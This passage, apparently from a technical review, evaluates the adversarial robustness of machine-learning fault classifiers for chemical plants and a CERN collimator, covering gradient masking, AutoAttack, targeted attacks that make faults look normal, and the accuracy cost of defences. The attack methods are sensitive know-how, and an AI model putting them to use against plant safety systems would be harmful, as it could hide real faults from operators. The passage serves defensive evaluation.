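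A model can also be robust up to its training budget but not much beyond it. Risse and colleagues found budget curves that changed slope at about that point, and they interpreted this as a possible sign of overfitting to the budget. If a plant trains and tests a classifier only at ε = 0.1, it will miss any drop in robustness at larger budgets.

Some researchers condense the curve into the area under it. This avoids choosing a budget, but very different models can have the same area. A classifier that is 80% accurate up to ε = 0.1 and always wrong beyond it has an area of 0.08, and so does one that is 40% accurate up to ε = 0.2. The first is twice as accurate as the second at ε = 0.05, but always wrong at ε = 0.15, where the second is still 40% accurate. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by this area, but advise checking where on the curve robustness matters for the application.

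### Several models at one budget

To draw a trade-off curve, evaluators fix the attack and its budget, then plot each model's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The undominated models form the curve, and an operator has no reason to choose any other model unless something besides these two measures matters.

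*Closing the Gap* (2023) traces such a curve by varying a setting of the defence and measuring both accuracies at each value. For adversarial training, the natural setting to vary is λ, the weight on attacked samples. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) describes λ as playing the same role in TRADES, a variant that penalizes the model when an attack changes its answer.

Suppose three versions of a fault classifier have these accuracies under PGD at ε = 0.1:

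| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.75 |

None of the three models dominates another, so all three are on the curve. A fourth model at (0.80, 0.55) would not be on it, because B scores higher on both measures.

Researchers often summarize the whole set by its hypervolume, which with two measures is simply an area. Each model covers the rectangle between its own point and a reference point, here the origin, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. It is easiest to calculate in vertical strips:

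| Clean accuracy | Width | Highest robust accuracy available | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 (C) | 0.5775 |
| 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.60 (B) | 0.0480 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 (A) | 0.0150 |
| **Total** | | | **0.6405** |

A dominated model adds nothing to the hypervolume. Removing B would lower it to 0.6165. A better model or a new one on the curve raises the hypervolume, so some researchers use it to guide automatic searches for model settings.

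Like other single scores, hypervolume can be a poor guide to a decision. One model at (0.80, 0.80) has a hypervolume of 0.64, about the same as A, B and C together. A plant that needs at least 85% clean accuracy could use A or B but not this model.

The reference point can reverse a ranking. If clean accuracy counts only above 0.70, the reference point is (0.70, 0), and the three models have a hypervolume of 0.1155, compared with 0.08 for the single model. If robust accuracy counts only above 0.50, the reference point is (0, 0.50), and the hypervolumes are 0.2005 for the three models and 0.24 for the single model. A report that gives a hypervolume therefore needs to include the reference point as well as the attack and budget.

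Small differences may also be noise. With 1,000 independent test windows, a measured robust accuracy of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.027, and the margin is wider if the windows overlap in time. The term "hypervolume" can also be confusing. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) uses "adversarial hypervolume" for a single model's robustness across attack sizes, which is closer to the area under a budget curve.

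### The missing baseline

Both plots need to include an undefended model to show how much a defence lowers accuracy. If ordinary training of the same network gives a clean accuracy of 0.91, model B has lost 6 points. If it gives 0.97, the loss is 12 points, although B's position on the plot is the same. Model A can't serve as this baseline, because it may itself be a lightly defended model that has already lost some accuracy.

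Bunzel collected such baselines for image classifiers in *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026. The benchmark covers 186 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard in four threat models, that is, four combinations of dataset and attack budget. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of each with several references, including the best and the median undefended model on public leaderboards, the best one available by the year in which the defended model appeared, and an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture. These are the mean gaps, in percentage points:

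| Dataset and budget | Models | Gap to matched architecture | Gap with exact matches only | Gap to best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, overall change of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The accuracy gap thus ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points against matched architectures, and from 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best undefended model. The second range shows how much accuracy one gives up by not using the best available model, but it also includes the effects of differences in network design and training data. The matched figures are therefore a better estimate of how much the defence itself reduces accuracy.

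However, 94 of the 184 models with a match have only a proxy, a related architecture with a published accuracy. For example, Bunzel found no published undefended accuracy for the large network WideResNet-70-16 and used that of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would have been more accurate after ordinary training, the proxy understates the accuracy lost to the defence. One defended WideResNet-70-16 scored 0.17 points above its proxy on CIFAR-10, which is weak evidence that the defence did not reduce its accuracy. Among the nine exact matches in that group, every defended model lost at least 0.84 points.

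Dropping the proxies reduces the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points, slightly increases both CIFAR-10 gaps and leaves ImageNet unchanged, since all of its matches were exact. The CIFAR-100 change is hard to interpret because only 10 of the 38 models have exact matches. The lower figure may reflect which defences remained as much as any error in the proxies.

The comparison has other mismatches. About a quarter of the defended models in the largest group trained on extra data, which may have restored some of the accuracy lost to the defence. For ImageNet, Bunzel used baselines trained with an original recipe, although a later, improved one was available. Stronger baselines would have widened the gap.

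A fault classifier will not necessarily lose the same 3.5 to 17.5 points. A budget of 8/255 of the pixel range has no direct equivalent for a flow meter or a valve position, and the readings in a plant depend on each other through controllers and mass balances. Some faults, such as fault 3, also overlap with normal operation, while others are obvious from one sensor. The loss varies widely even among photographs. With the same budget, the matched gap is more than twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although both contain small images. The method in *VanillaBench* is more useful to a plant than its figures. A plant can apply it better than Bunzel could, by training the same network on the same windows with and without the defence.

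### When the attack fails and the model gets the credit

All of these comparisons depend on the attack finding most of the harmful changes. With gradient masking, the gradient no longer leads to harmful inputs, so the attack misses them and the model looks robust.

The two-sensor classifier from the introduction to FGSM can show how easily this happens. Multiply its score by 1,000:

s = 1000 · (−2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

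Every input's score keeps its sign, so the classifier's answers don't change. But the faulty window's score rises from 0.2 to 200. This puts the probability of the fault so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss is smaller than 10⁻⁸⁰, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it leaves the window unchanged. A tester would count the window as robust at ε = 0.1, although the same two shifts of 0.1 still make the classifier miss the fault.

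In this case the remedy is to follow the gradient of the score instead of the loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They distinguished three causes and found a way around each:

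- Some defences contain a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding the inputs. The attacker runs the full model forwards but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some add randomness, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- Some process the input through so many successive steps that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through those steps.

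A classifier may be robust even if its gradient is useless to an attacker. Rounding did stop the attack on Nakkiran's switches, but it may not protect continuous sensor readings, so the tester has to try an attack that works around the rounding.

Masking can also arise by accident. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a weak form of adversarial training can leave a network with misleading gradients near the training data, so that FGSM fails to find harmful inputs that still exist. They advise against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. This advice applies to fault diagnosis, where FGSM is often used for both training and testing, and where researchers have found masking in a benchmark.

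Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- FGSM or another one-step attack does more damage than an iterative attack such as PGD.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the inputs without limit.
- Random changes cause errors on windows where the gradient-based attack found none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

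Most of these are easy to check, and a budget curve that extends to large enough budgets shows two of them. Carlini and colleagues add that if an attack has run for long enough, doubling the number of steps should not increase its success.

The five checks can expose a bad test, but a defence can pass all of them and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed such a defence, which injects random noise into the network, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

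### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make testing less dependent on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on ratios of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to patches of the image and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient.

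A sample counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose that, out of ten samples, one attack succeeds on samples 1 to 4 and another on samples 3 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but only 40% of the samples withstand both.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models this way. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. Three of their results on CIFAR-10, from defences by Atzmon, Pang and Xiao with their respective colleagues, show why one attack is not enough. The budget is about 0.031 of the pixel range, and the figures are the percentages of images still classified correctly:

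| Attack | Atzmon | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| PGD version, cross-entropy loss | 79.7 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| PGD version, ratio loss | 41.2 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| FAB | 40.7 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 48.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four together | 40.2 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Figure in the original paper | 43.2 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

Pang's model would appear to be among the most robust ever made if it were tested only with the cross-entropy version of the attack, but a different attack fools it on every image. Xiao's model keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which its designers intended to disrupt the gradient. FAB never succeeds against it, and Square Attack does more damage than any gradient-based attack, which is one of the warning signs of a misleading measurement.

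A weak attack can distort a trade-off curve just as badly. If a stronger attack lowered model C's robust accuracy from 0.75 to 0.55, B would dominate C, and the hypervolume of the three models would drop from 0.6405 to 0.525.

AutoAttack is still a popular test in 2026, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and stronger combinations of attacks exist. Scionis and colleagues used a larger set of attacks to lower the robust accuracy of one ImageNet model from 20.3% to 15.5% when the budget limited the overall size of the change. The larger set was no more effective than AutoAttack on average when the budget limited the change to each pixel separately, which is the kind of budget most fault-diagnosis studies use.

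AutoAttack must be used with care on sensor data. It was tuned on images, whose pixel values have fixed limits, while standardized readings can be negative or larger than 1. Square Attack also changes neighbouring pixels together. In a window of readings, neighbouring columns may be unrelated sensors, so the attack may be less effective.

An adaptive attack goes further than any fixed set of attacks, because the tester designs it with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation. Like cryptographers, they assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and may lack only a small, easily replaced secret, such as a key.

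Even careful researchers find it hard to design adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all 13 of the recent defences they selected, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Many of those papers had reused an attack designed for a different defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers and needed no new techniques, but no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

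That conclusion may not last. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published defences, given each defence's paper and code. The best agent succeeded 21% of the time in March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then.

Stronger tests can only lower a model's measured robustness. Scionis and colleagues point out that if a new model does worse under a quick attack than the current model does under a thorough one, no further testing can reverse the result, so the new model doesn't need the thorough attack. If the new model does better, the comparison is inconclusive. A new defence that its developers tested with FGSM may look better than an old one tested with AutoAttack only because FGSM is weaker.

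### Missed faults behind a steady accuracy

Even a perfect attack would leave a problem with accuracy itself, which counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. The following invented example has 1,000 unaltered test windows, 600 from normal operation and 200 from each of two faults. The table shows how an undefended and a defended model classify them:

| True state | Model | Answer: normal | Answer: warm cooling water | Answer: loss of feed |
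|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (600) | Undefended | 540 | 40 | 20 |
| | Defended | 590 | 5 | 5 |
| Warm cooling water (200) | Undefended | 10 | 170 | 20 |
| | Defended | 70 | 125 | 5 |
| Loss of feed (200) | Undefended | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| | Defended | 10 | 5 | 185 |

The defended model misses more faults than the undefended one, although both have a clean accuracy of 90% (900 of 1,000 windows correct). The undefended model labels 10 of the 400 faulty windows "normal" (2.5%), while the defended model labels 80 of them "normal" (20%). Clean accuracy doesn't show this increase because the defended model makes fewer errors of other kinds, mainly false alarms, which fall from 60 to 10.

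Nearly all of the added misses come from the cooling-water fault, whose miss rate rises from 5% to 35%. A defence could plausibly have this effect, because adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on the kind of weak evidence that reveals this fault.

Averaging the accuracy over the three classes gives 90.0% for the undefended model and 84.4% for the defended one, so the problem is at least visible. With many faults, even this average can hide a serious failure. If a test set contains equal numbers of windows from normal operation and each of 28 faults, a model that always misses one fault loses only 3.4 percentage points. A useful report therefore gives the false-alarm rate and, for each fault, how often the model identifies it, mistakes it for another fault, or classifies it as normal.

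The same figures matter under attack, but an ordinary robustness test doesn't measure them. PGD and AutoAttack search for any wrong answer, so a window counts as broken whether the model outputs "normal" or another fault. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs classified as harmless. The equivalent in a plant is a fault classified as normal operation.

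Counting the "normal" answers after an ordinary attack would understate the risk that an attacker could hide faults. Suppose the attack makes the model misclassify 120 of 200 faulty windows, 30 as normal and 90 as the wrong fault. Some of those 90 might also have passed as normal if the attack had aimed for that answer. To measure the risk, the tester has to run a targeted attack that raises the score for "normal" on every faulty window, and report the result for each fault separately.

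## What do the measurements show for chemical processes?

For chemical processes, the most detailed figures come from the Tennessee Eastman benchmark that Pozdnyakov and colleagues published in May 2024. Adversarial training lowered their classifiers' clean accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points, and accuracy fell only slightly further under any attack up to a budget of 0.30. Two years earlier, another team found that a weak form of adversarial training lowered clean accuracy very little on the same simulated plant. Differences in budget and attack strength may explain much of this disagreement.

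### Three networks and six attacks

Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained three kinds of network on windows of 32 time steps. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the window as one long list of 1,664 numbers. The network of gated recurrent units (GRU) reads it one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters along the time axis. Their clean accuracies were similar:

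| Network | Parameters | Passes through the training data | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3,452,949 | 20 | 88.73 ± 0.02 |
| GRU | 204,565 | 5 | 90.67 ± 0.41 |
| TCN | 151,935 | 10 | 89.85 ± 0.97 |

The MLP's parameter count, and perhaps some of these results, may come from an older dataset with 20 faults. The paper describes 28 faults, which with normal operation would need 29 outputs. With that many outputs, no number of hidden units gives the MLP's total of 3,452,949 parameters. A network with 1,664 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 21 outputs has exactly that total, and 21 outputs would match the older dataset's 20 faults plus normal operation. In *AADMIP* (August 2024), Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues presented a test system that supports both datasets.

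The benchmark has four white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner) and two black-box attacks. One black-box attack adds random noise, moving each reading up or down by ε with equal probability. In the other, the attacker trains an MLP to copy the classifier's outputs and runs FGSM on the copy. Pozdnyakov and colleagues ran all six attacks at 20 budgets from 0.015 to 0.30.

They also tested five defences. Adversarial training, gradient regularization and defensive distillation change how the network learns. The other two process the readings before classification. One rounds them to a limited number of levels, and the other passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input.

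### What happens without a defence?

These are the percentages of windows that the undefended networks still classified correctly at the smallest and largest budgets:

| Attack | MLP, 0.015 | GRU, 0.015 | TCN, 0.015 | MLP, 0.30 | GRU, 0.30 | TCN, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 89 | 90 | 89 | 50 | 40 | 42 |
| FGSM | 60 | 55 | 57 | 46 | 30 | 31 |
| FGSM on a copied model | 65 | 71 | 62 | 31 | 28 | 33 |
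| PGD | 54 | 53 | 55 | 46 | 14 | 29 |
| DeepFool | 61 | 50 | 57 | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 61 | 54 | 58 | 24 | 22 | 19 |

A perturbation budget of 0.015 equals 0.03 °C for a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C. PGD attacks within this budget reduced accuracy from about 90% to between 53% and 55%, while random noise of the same size had practically no effect.

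Small perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss. Under PGD, the TCN lost 43 points of accuracy by a perturbation budget of 0.03 and another 18 between 0.03 and 0.30.

At a perturbation size of 0.015, an attacker without access to the model does slightly less damage than one with access, but soon catches up as the perturbation grows. At 0.03, the attack through a copied model left accuracies of 52% to 54%, lower than those left by direct FGSM at 0.015.

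Somewhat larger random errors were also harmful. Noise of 0.06 standard deviations reduced the GRU to 54% and the TCN to 55%, although the MLP still reached 76%. A classifier this sensitive could fail because of a worn sensor, even without an attacker. The scaling may explain this sensitivity. Some faults push readings far from their normal values, which inflates the standard deviation if it is calculated over all the runs. An error of 0.06 standard deviations could then be large compared with a sensor's usual fluctuations.

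PGD overstates the MLP's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.30 by at least 15 points. The MLP's accuracy under PGD stayed at 46% from a budget of 0.09 up to 0.30, but the copied-model attack lowered it to 31% at 0.30. When a black-box attack like this one is more effective than a white-box attack like PGD, it is one sign of gradient masking. Nobody had tried to defend this network, but it may have become so confident in its answers that the gradient of its loss was close to zero.

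A few entries in the published table look like clerical errors. The MLP's undefended results under DeepFool and under Carlini and Wagner are identical at all eleven budgets, falling from 61% to 24%. The two attacks use different algorithms, and their results on the TCN differ by 12 points at a budget of 0.30, so one row is probably a copy of the other. It isn't clear which attack the figures belong to. The GRU's accuracy under the copied-model attack drops from 39% to 28% in the last step, after falling by at most two points per step since 0.06, so the 28 may be a misprint for 38. Neither entry changes the overall result, since PGD alone had already cut accuracy to about half at the smallest budget.

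### What adversarial training cost

Pozdnyakov and colleagues used equal amounts of clean and attacked data for adversarial training. They tried four versions of this training on the TCN, generating the attacks with either FGSM or PGD and either fixing the budget at 0.1 or choosing it randomly for each window from 0.015 to 0.30.

| Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy of the TCN |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
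| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 90% |
| FGSM, mixed budgets | 78% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 78% |
| PGD, mixed budgets | 77% |

FGSM training at a single budget of 0.1 does not seem to reduce accuracy, but it gave no protection at budgets of 0.05 or 0.2. The failure at 0.05 is more revealing, because a classifier that withstood all attacks of up to 0.1 would also withstand smaller ones. This network had learned to handle only one kind of input. FGSM shifts nearly every reading by the full budget, so a network can learn to recognize shifts of exactly 0.1 without becoming less sensitive to others.

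PGD leaves a less regular pattern because it can change some readings by less than the limit. Training on it at the single budget of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Pozdnyakov and colleagues conclude that one can train against a specific budget without losing clean accuracy, but their figures support this only for FGSM.

The main comparison used PGD with mixed budgets to defend all three networks. The TCN's clean accuracy fell from 90% to 77%, but its robust accuracy stayed near 75%, with 73% under PGD at 0.30 and 72% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. The other two networks behaved almost identically. With noise of 0.015, which is nearly the same as clean data, the defended MLP scored 77% and the GRU 76%, so they lost about 12 and 15 points. At 0.30, none of the six attacks brought either below 71%.

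The copied-model attack did no more damage to the defended networks than PGD did, so they don't show the warning sign seen in the undefended MLP. But the benchmark doesn't include AutoAttack or any attack designed for a particular defence, so 72% is still an upper bound.

The defended TCN lost 13 points of accuracy before any attack and only five more at a budget of 0.30. Plausibly, it stopped recognizing windows where the only evidence of a fault was weak traces in many readings, but still recognized those where a fault moves some reading by much more than 0.30. Checking this would require results for each fault, but the paper gives only overall accuracy. Results for each fault also matter for safety because, if the test windows were spread evenly over the classes, a 13-point loss could mean either slightly more errors on every fault or that the classifier now misses about three faults altogether.

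The loss also depends on how closely the plant's data resemble the training data. With random noise of 0.03, the undefended GRU scored 75%, one point less than the defended one. At 0.06, it scored 22 points less. A plant whose sensors are a little noisier than the simulator's could therefore gain accuracy from adversarial training even if nobody attacks it.

The training budget can easily affect a comparison of defences. In *AADMIP*, Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that adversarial training was the best defence against the Carlini and Wagner attack only at attack budgets close to 0.1, and that rounding the readings was better at all others. They don't give the training budget, but one would expect this result from networks trained only at 0.1. Adversarial training has no such peak in the main benchmark, which uses mixed budgets.

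The same paper illustrates an attack that creates a false alarm. Small changes to the reactor temperature and other readings in a window from normal operation make the classifier output fault 16, one of the faults whose cause Downs and Vogel did not identify. Such an alarm would give a maintenance crew little idea of where to start looking.

### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization is another way to weaken these attacks. It keeps the gradient of the loss small by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the gradient at each training window. Pozdnyakov and colleagues estimated the gradient from the change in the loss over a step of 0.001 and gave the penalty a weight of 1. Other settings made little difference.

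This protected the TCN well against small attacks. Under PGD it scored 79% at both 0.015 and 0.03, compared with 55% and 47% without a defence. But accuracy fell to 61% at 0.06 and 43% at 0.09, and from 0.12 onwards the regularized network did worse than the undefended one. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack at 0.30, it classified only 5% of windows correctly. The penalty applies to the slope of the loss only at the training windows, so the loss can still rise steeply a short distance away.

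The defence worked better against random noise. With noise of 0.15, the regularized TCN still scored 78%, compared with 47% for the undefended one. This might be enough for an operator who worries mainly about worn or badly calibrated sensors, but the defence also lowers accuracy on clean data. With noise of only 0.015, the regularized networks scored 6 to 11 points lower than the undefended ones.

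*AADMIP* is more favourable to gradient regularization. It describes the defence as suitable for the TCN under the Carlini and Wagner attack but much less effective for the other two networks. The benchmark supports this assessment up to a budget of about 0.09 and contradicts it at larger budgets.

### Why distillation only looked free

Defensive distillation trains two networks in succession. The first divides its scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The second learns to reproduce these softened probabilities at the same temperature, and is then used without the division. Pozdnyakov and colleagues chose a temperature of 100, so the scores that the second network converts into probabilities in use are about 100 times as large as those it converted in training. Scores this large can leave FGSM and PGD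 with no gradient to follow, as in the two-sensor example when the score was multiplied by 1,000.

The distilled networks had almost the same accuracy as undefended ones on nearly clean data. These are their scores at a budget of 0.30:

| Attack | MLP | GRU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88% | 83% | 87% |
| PGD | 88% | 82% | 81% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 45% | 56% |
| Random noise | 50% | 43% | 42% |
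| FGSM on a copied model | 31% | 34% | 26% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 24% | 32% | 23% |

Distillation made the MLP seem almost immune to FGSM and PGD, with no apparent drawback, but other attacks still worked. Random changes, decided by a coin toss for each reading, did far more damage than PGD, so PGD was nowhere near the worst case. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses differences between scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, so large scores don't stop it in the same way. It reduced the MLP to 24% accuracy, the same figure as in the doubtful row for the undefended network. The copied-model attack doesn't need the original network's gradient, and it was about as effective with distillation as without.

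Pozdnyakov and colleagues call distillation a gradient-masking technique and warn that other attacks still work, but they describe the results as good protection against FGSM and PGD. That protection would probably disappear if the attacker divided the scores by 100 before computing the gradient.

It is therefore safer to judge each defence by whichever of the six attacks does the most damage. For the TCN, this gives the following percentages:

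| Defence | Clean | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 55 | 42 | 31 | 19 |
| Adversarial training (PGD, mixed budgets) | 77 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 |
| Gradient regularization | about 81 | 79 | 50 | 22 | 5 |
| Defensive distillation | about 91 | 52 | 41 | 32 | 23 |

The two approximate clean accuracies are each network's highest score under any attack at 0.015. The scores in the other columns would be lower if Pozdnyakov and colleagues had counted a window as robust only when all six attacks failed on it.

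Distillation performs almost the same as no defence here. Gradient regularization is slightly better than adversarial training on both measures at 0.015, so an operator who was certain that attackers could not exceed 0.015 would have no reason to choose adversarial training. At 0.06, gradient regularization is 26 points worse than adversarial training.

### Can weak adversarial training be almost free?

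*Attack and Defense* (Zhuo, Yin and Ge, August 2022) compared attacks and defences on Tennessee Eastman data. Both it and the later benchmark found that a black-box attack on a fault classifier is nearly as strong as white-box FGSM. But *Attack and Defense* called weak adversarial training "excellent" because it greatly improved accuracy under attack with a negligible decrease in clean accuracy.

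Adversarial training can be weak because it uses a small budget or a weak attack, and these causes have very different implications for an operator.

Training with a small perturbation budget could plausibly reduce clean accuracy only slightly. In theory, the drop at small budgets should grow roughly with the square of the budget, at least if the boundaries between the classes are smooth. PGD training at 0.1 lowered the TCN's clean accuracy by 12 points, so by this rule training at 0.03 would lower it by only about one. That is probably too optimistic, because the rule fails at larger budgets, where extending the training to 0.30 lowered accuracy by just one more point. The drop must grow steeply somewhere below 0.1, but the benchmark has no PGD training confined to that range. Gradient regularization, which also protects only against small changes, lowered the TCN's clean accuracy by around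 nine points.

Even so, weak training of this kind could help a lot, because perturbations of 0.03 were enough to cause about 60% of the damage that attacks did to the undefended TCN. The classifier would still be exposed to any attacker who can make larger perturbations.

If the training is weak because of the attack it uses, the apparent gain in robustness may not be real. The TCN trained on FGSM at 0.1 kept its full clean accuracy, and testing it only with FGSM at 0.1 would also have shown a large gain in robustness. That gain did not hold under attacks at 0.05 and 0.2.

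The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as adequate protection. Pozdnyakov and colleagues wanted a defence that works against every attack up to 0.30, and theirs lowered accuracy by 13 points. Protection up to 0.03 might lower it much less, but it would be wrong to expect their 72% at 0.30 with a loss as small as the one Zhuo and colleagues found.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested a universal attack, which applies one fixed pattern of changes to every window and so would suit an attacker who can't compute a new change every three minutes. They found it was not significantly stronger than random noise. This is reassuring at a budget of 0.015, where noise was harmless in the 2024 benchmark, but less so at 0.06, where the TCN lost 35 points to noise alone.

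### Are fault detectors safer?

Zhuo and colleagues found that fault detectors are inherently more robust than fault classifiers, and that strong adversarial training protects them well. Part of the difference probably arises because an attack that makes one fault look like another succeeds against a classifier, whereas a detector would still raise the alarm.

Obvious faults are also hard to hide from many detectors. These detectors learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm when the sum of squared deviations from it exceeds a threshold. If a fault moves one reading five standard deviations from its expected value, that reading adds 25 to the sum. An attacker who can shift the reading by at most 0.1 standard deviations can reduce this to 4.9², or about 24, which is unlikely to prevent the alarm.

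A detector may miss subtle faults even without an attack. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested five detectors on the Tennessee Eastman Process. Their autoencoder had an accuracy of 86% on the loss of feed A but only 10% on fault 19. Their best detector, which predicts each reading from all the others, reached 99.7% on the loss of feed A and 69% on fault 19. A detector can look robust on a fault like 19 because its accuracy is already so low that an attack can't reduce it much.

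Detectors can also fail when an attacker contaminates the training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed, with three kinds of contamination at four budgets. Detectors that performed well on clean data were not necessarily robust. These were poisoning attacks, so the result doesn't contradict Zhuo and colleagues' finding about evasion, but it is a reason not to treat detectors as safe in general.

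### Newer networks

Recent work has raised clean accuracy on this process well above the 90% of the 2024 benchmark. In November 2026, Ammar Khodja and colleagues reported 98.76% for a recurrent network that reads each sequence forwards and backwards, compared with 91% for a random forest and 93% for XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. Separate models detected whether something was wrong, and the classifiers only had to tell 20 faults apart, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Pozdnyakov and colleagues.

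They tested no attacks. The extra accuracy could come from combining weak traces of a fault over time. A small attack can reverse that kind of evidence, so a defence might then lower this network's accuracy by more than 13 points. The network could instead be separating the faults more widely, in which case a defence would lower its accuracy by less. Clean accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

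Measuring this would take little new software, because AIRI's *FDD Defense*, the code library for the 2024 benchmark, contains all six attacks and accepts the same simulated data. However, its introductory example trains a network against FGSM at a budget of 0.05 and then measures its accuracy under the same attack and budget. A user who runs only this example could easily mistake a network like the FGSM-trained TCN for a robust one.

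## Do other machines show the same cost, and when has robustness been free?

Studies of a particle accelerator, a wind turbine and motor bearings report that adversarial training left clean accuracy unchanged or raised it, in contrast to the loss of 12 to 15 points on the Tennessee Eastman Process. The accelerator study is the most convincing, although its gain in clean accuracy comes from a single test window. In the others, an easy dataset, a weak attack or a poorly trained baseline could explain much of the result.

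### Crystal alignment at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. A crystal only works within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate it while two monitors record the radiation from lost particles. At the right angle, losses usually fall near the crystal and peak at the absorber. A small convolutional network reads windows of the two signals and labels each one "channeling" (aligned), "partial well" (a weaker effect at an undesirable angle) or "no channeling". The task is the same as a fault classifier's, except that the labels describe alignment instead of faults.

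Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, took the trained network and trained it further on windows attacked with PGD. Their attacker can add one disturbance that affects both monitors, as a change in the beam would, and a smaller independent one to each. The table gives the largest total change per reading, in standard deviations of that monitor's signal within the window:

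| Largest change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.06 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.12 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.24 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The test set has 296 windows, so the clean gain of 0.4 points means the network got 279 right instead of 278. This is too little to show that the defence improves clean accuracy. However, there was clearly no loss as large as the one on the Tennessee Eastman Process, which would have meant at least 35 fewer correct windows.

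The gain in robustness is clear at 0.24, where 55 more windows withstood the attack. At 0.06 only 14 more did, which is about the difference Fink and colleagues found between two software versions of PGD when they ran both on the original network at 0.12. They also count a window as robust if the attack can't change the network's answer, even if that answer was wrong. If only correct answers counted, robust accuracy could be up to six points lower.

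They ran the attack through the network's real preprocessing, which rescales every window and pads short ones with zeros. A simpler attack that ignored these steps seemed to leave only 9.5% of windows robust. When they checked each of its changes in the deployed system, the figure rose to 76.7%, because most of the changes were impossible or harmless there. A careless test can therefore make a network look much less robust than it is, which is the opposite of the error that gradient masking causes.

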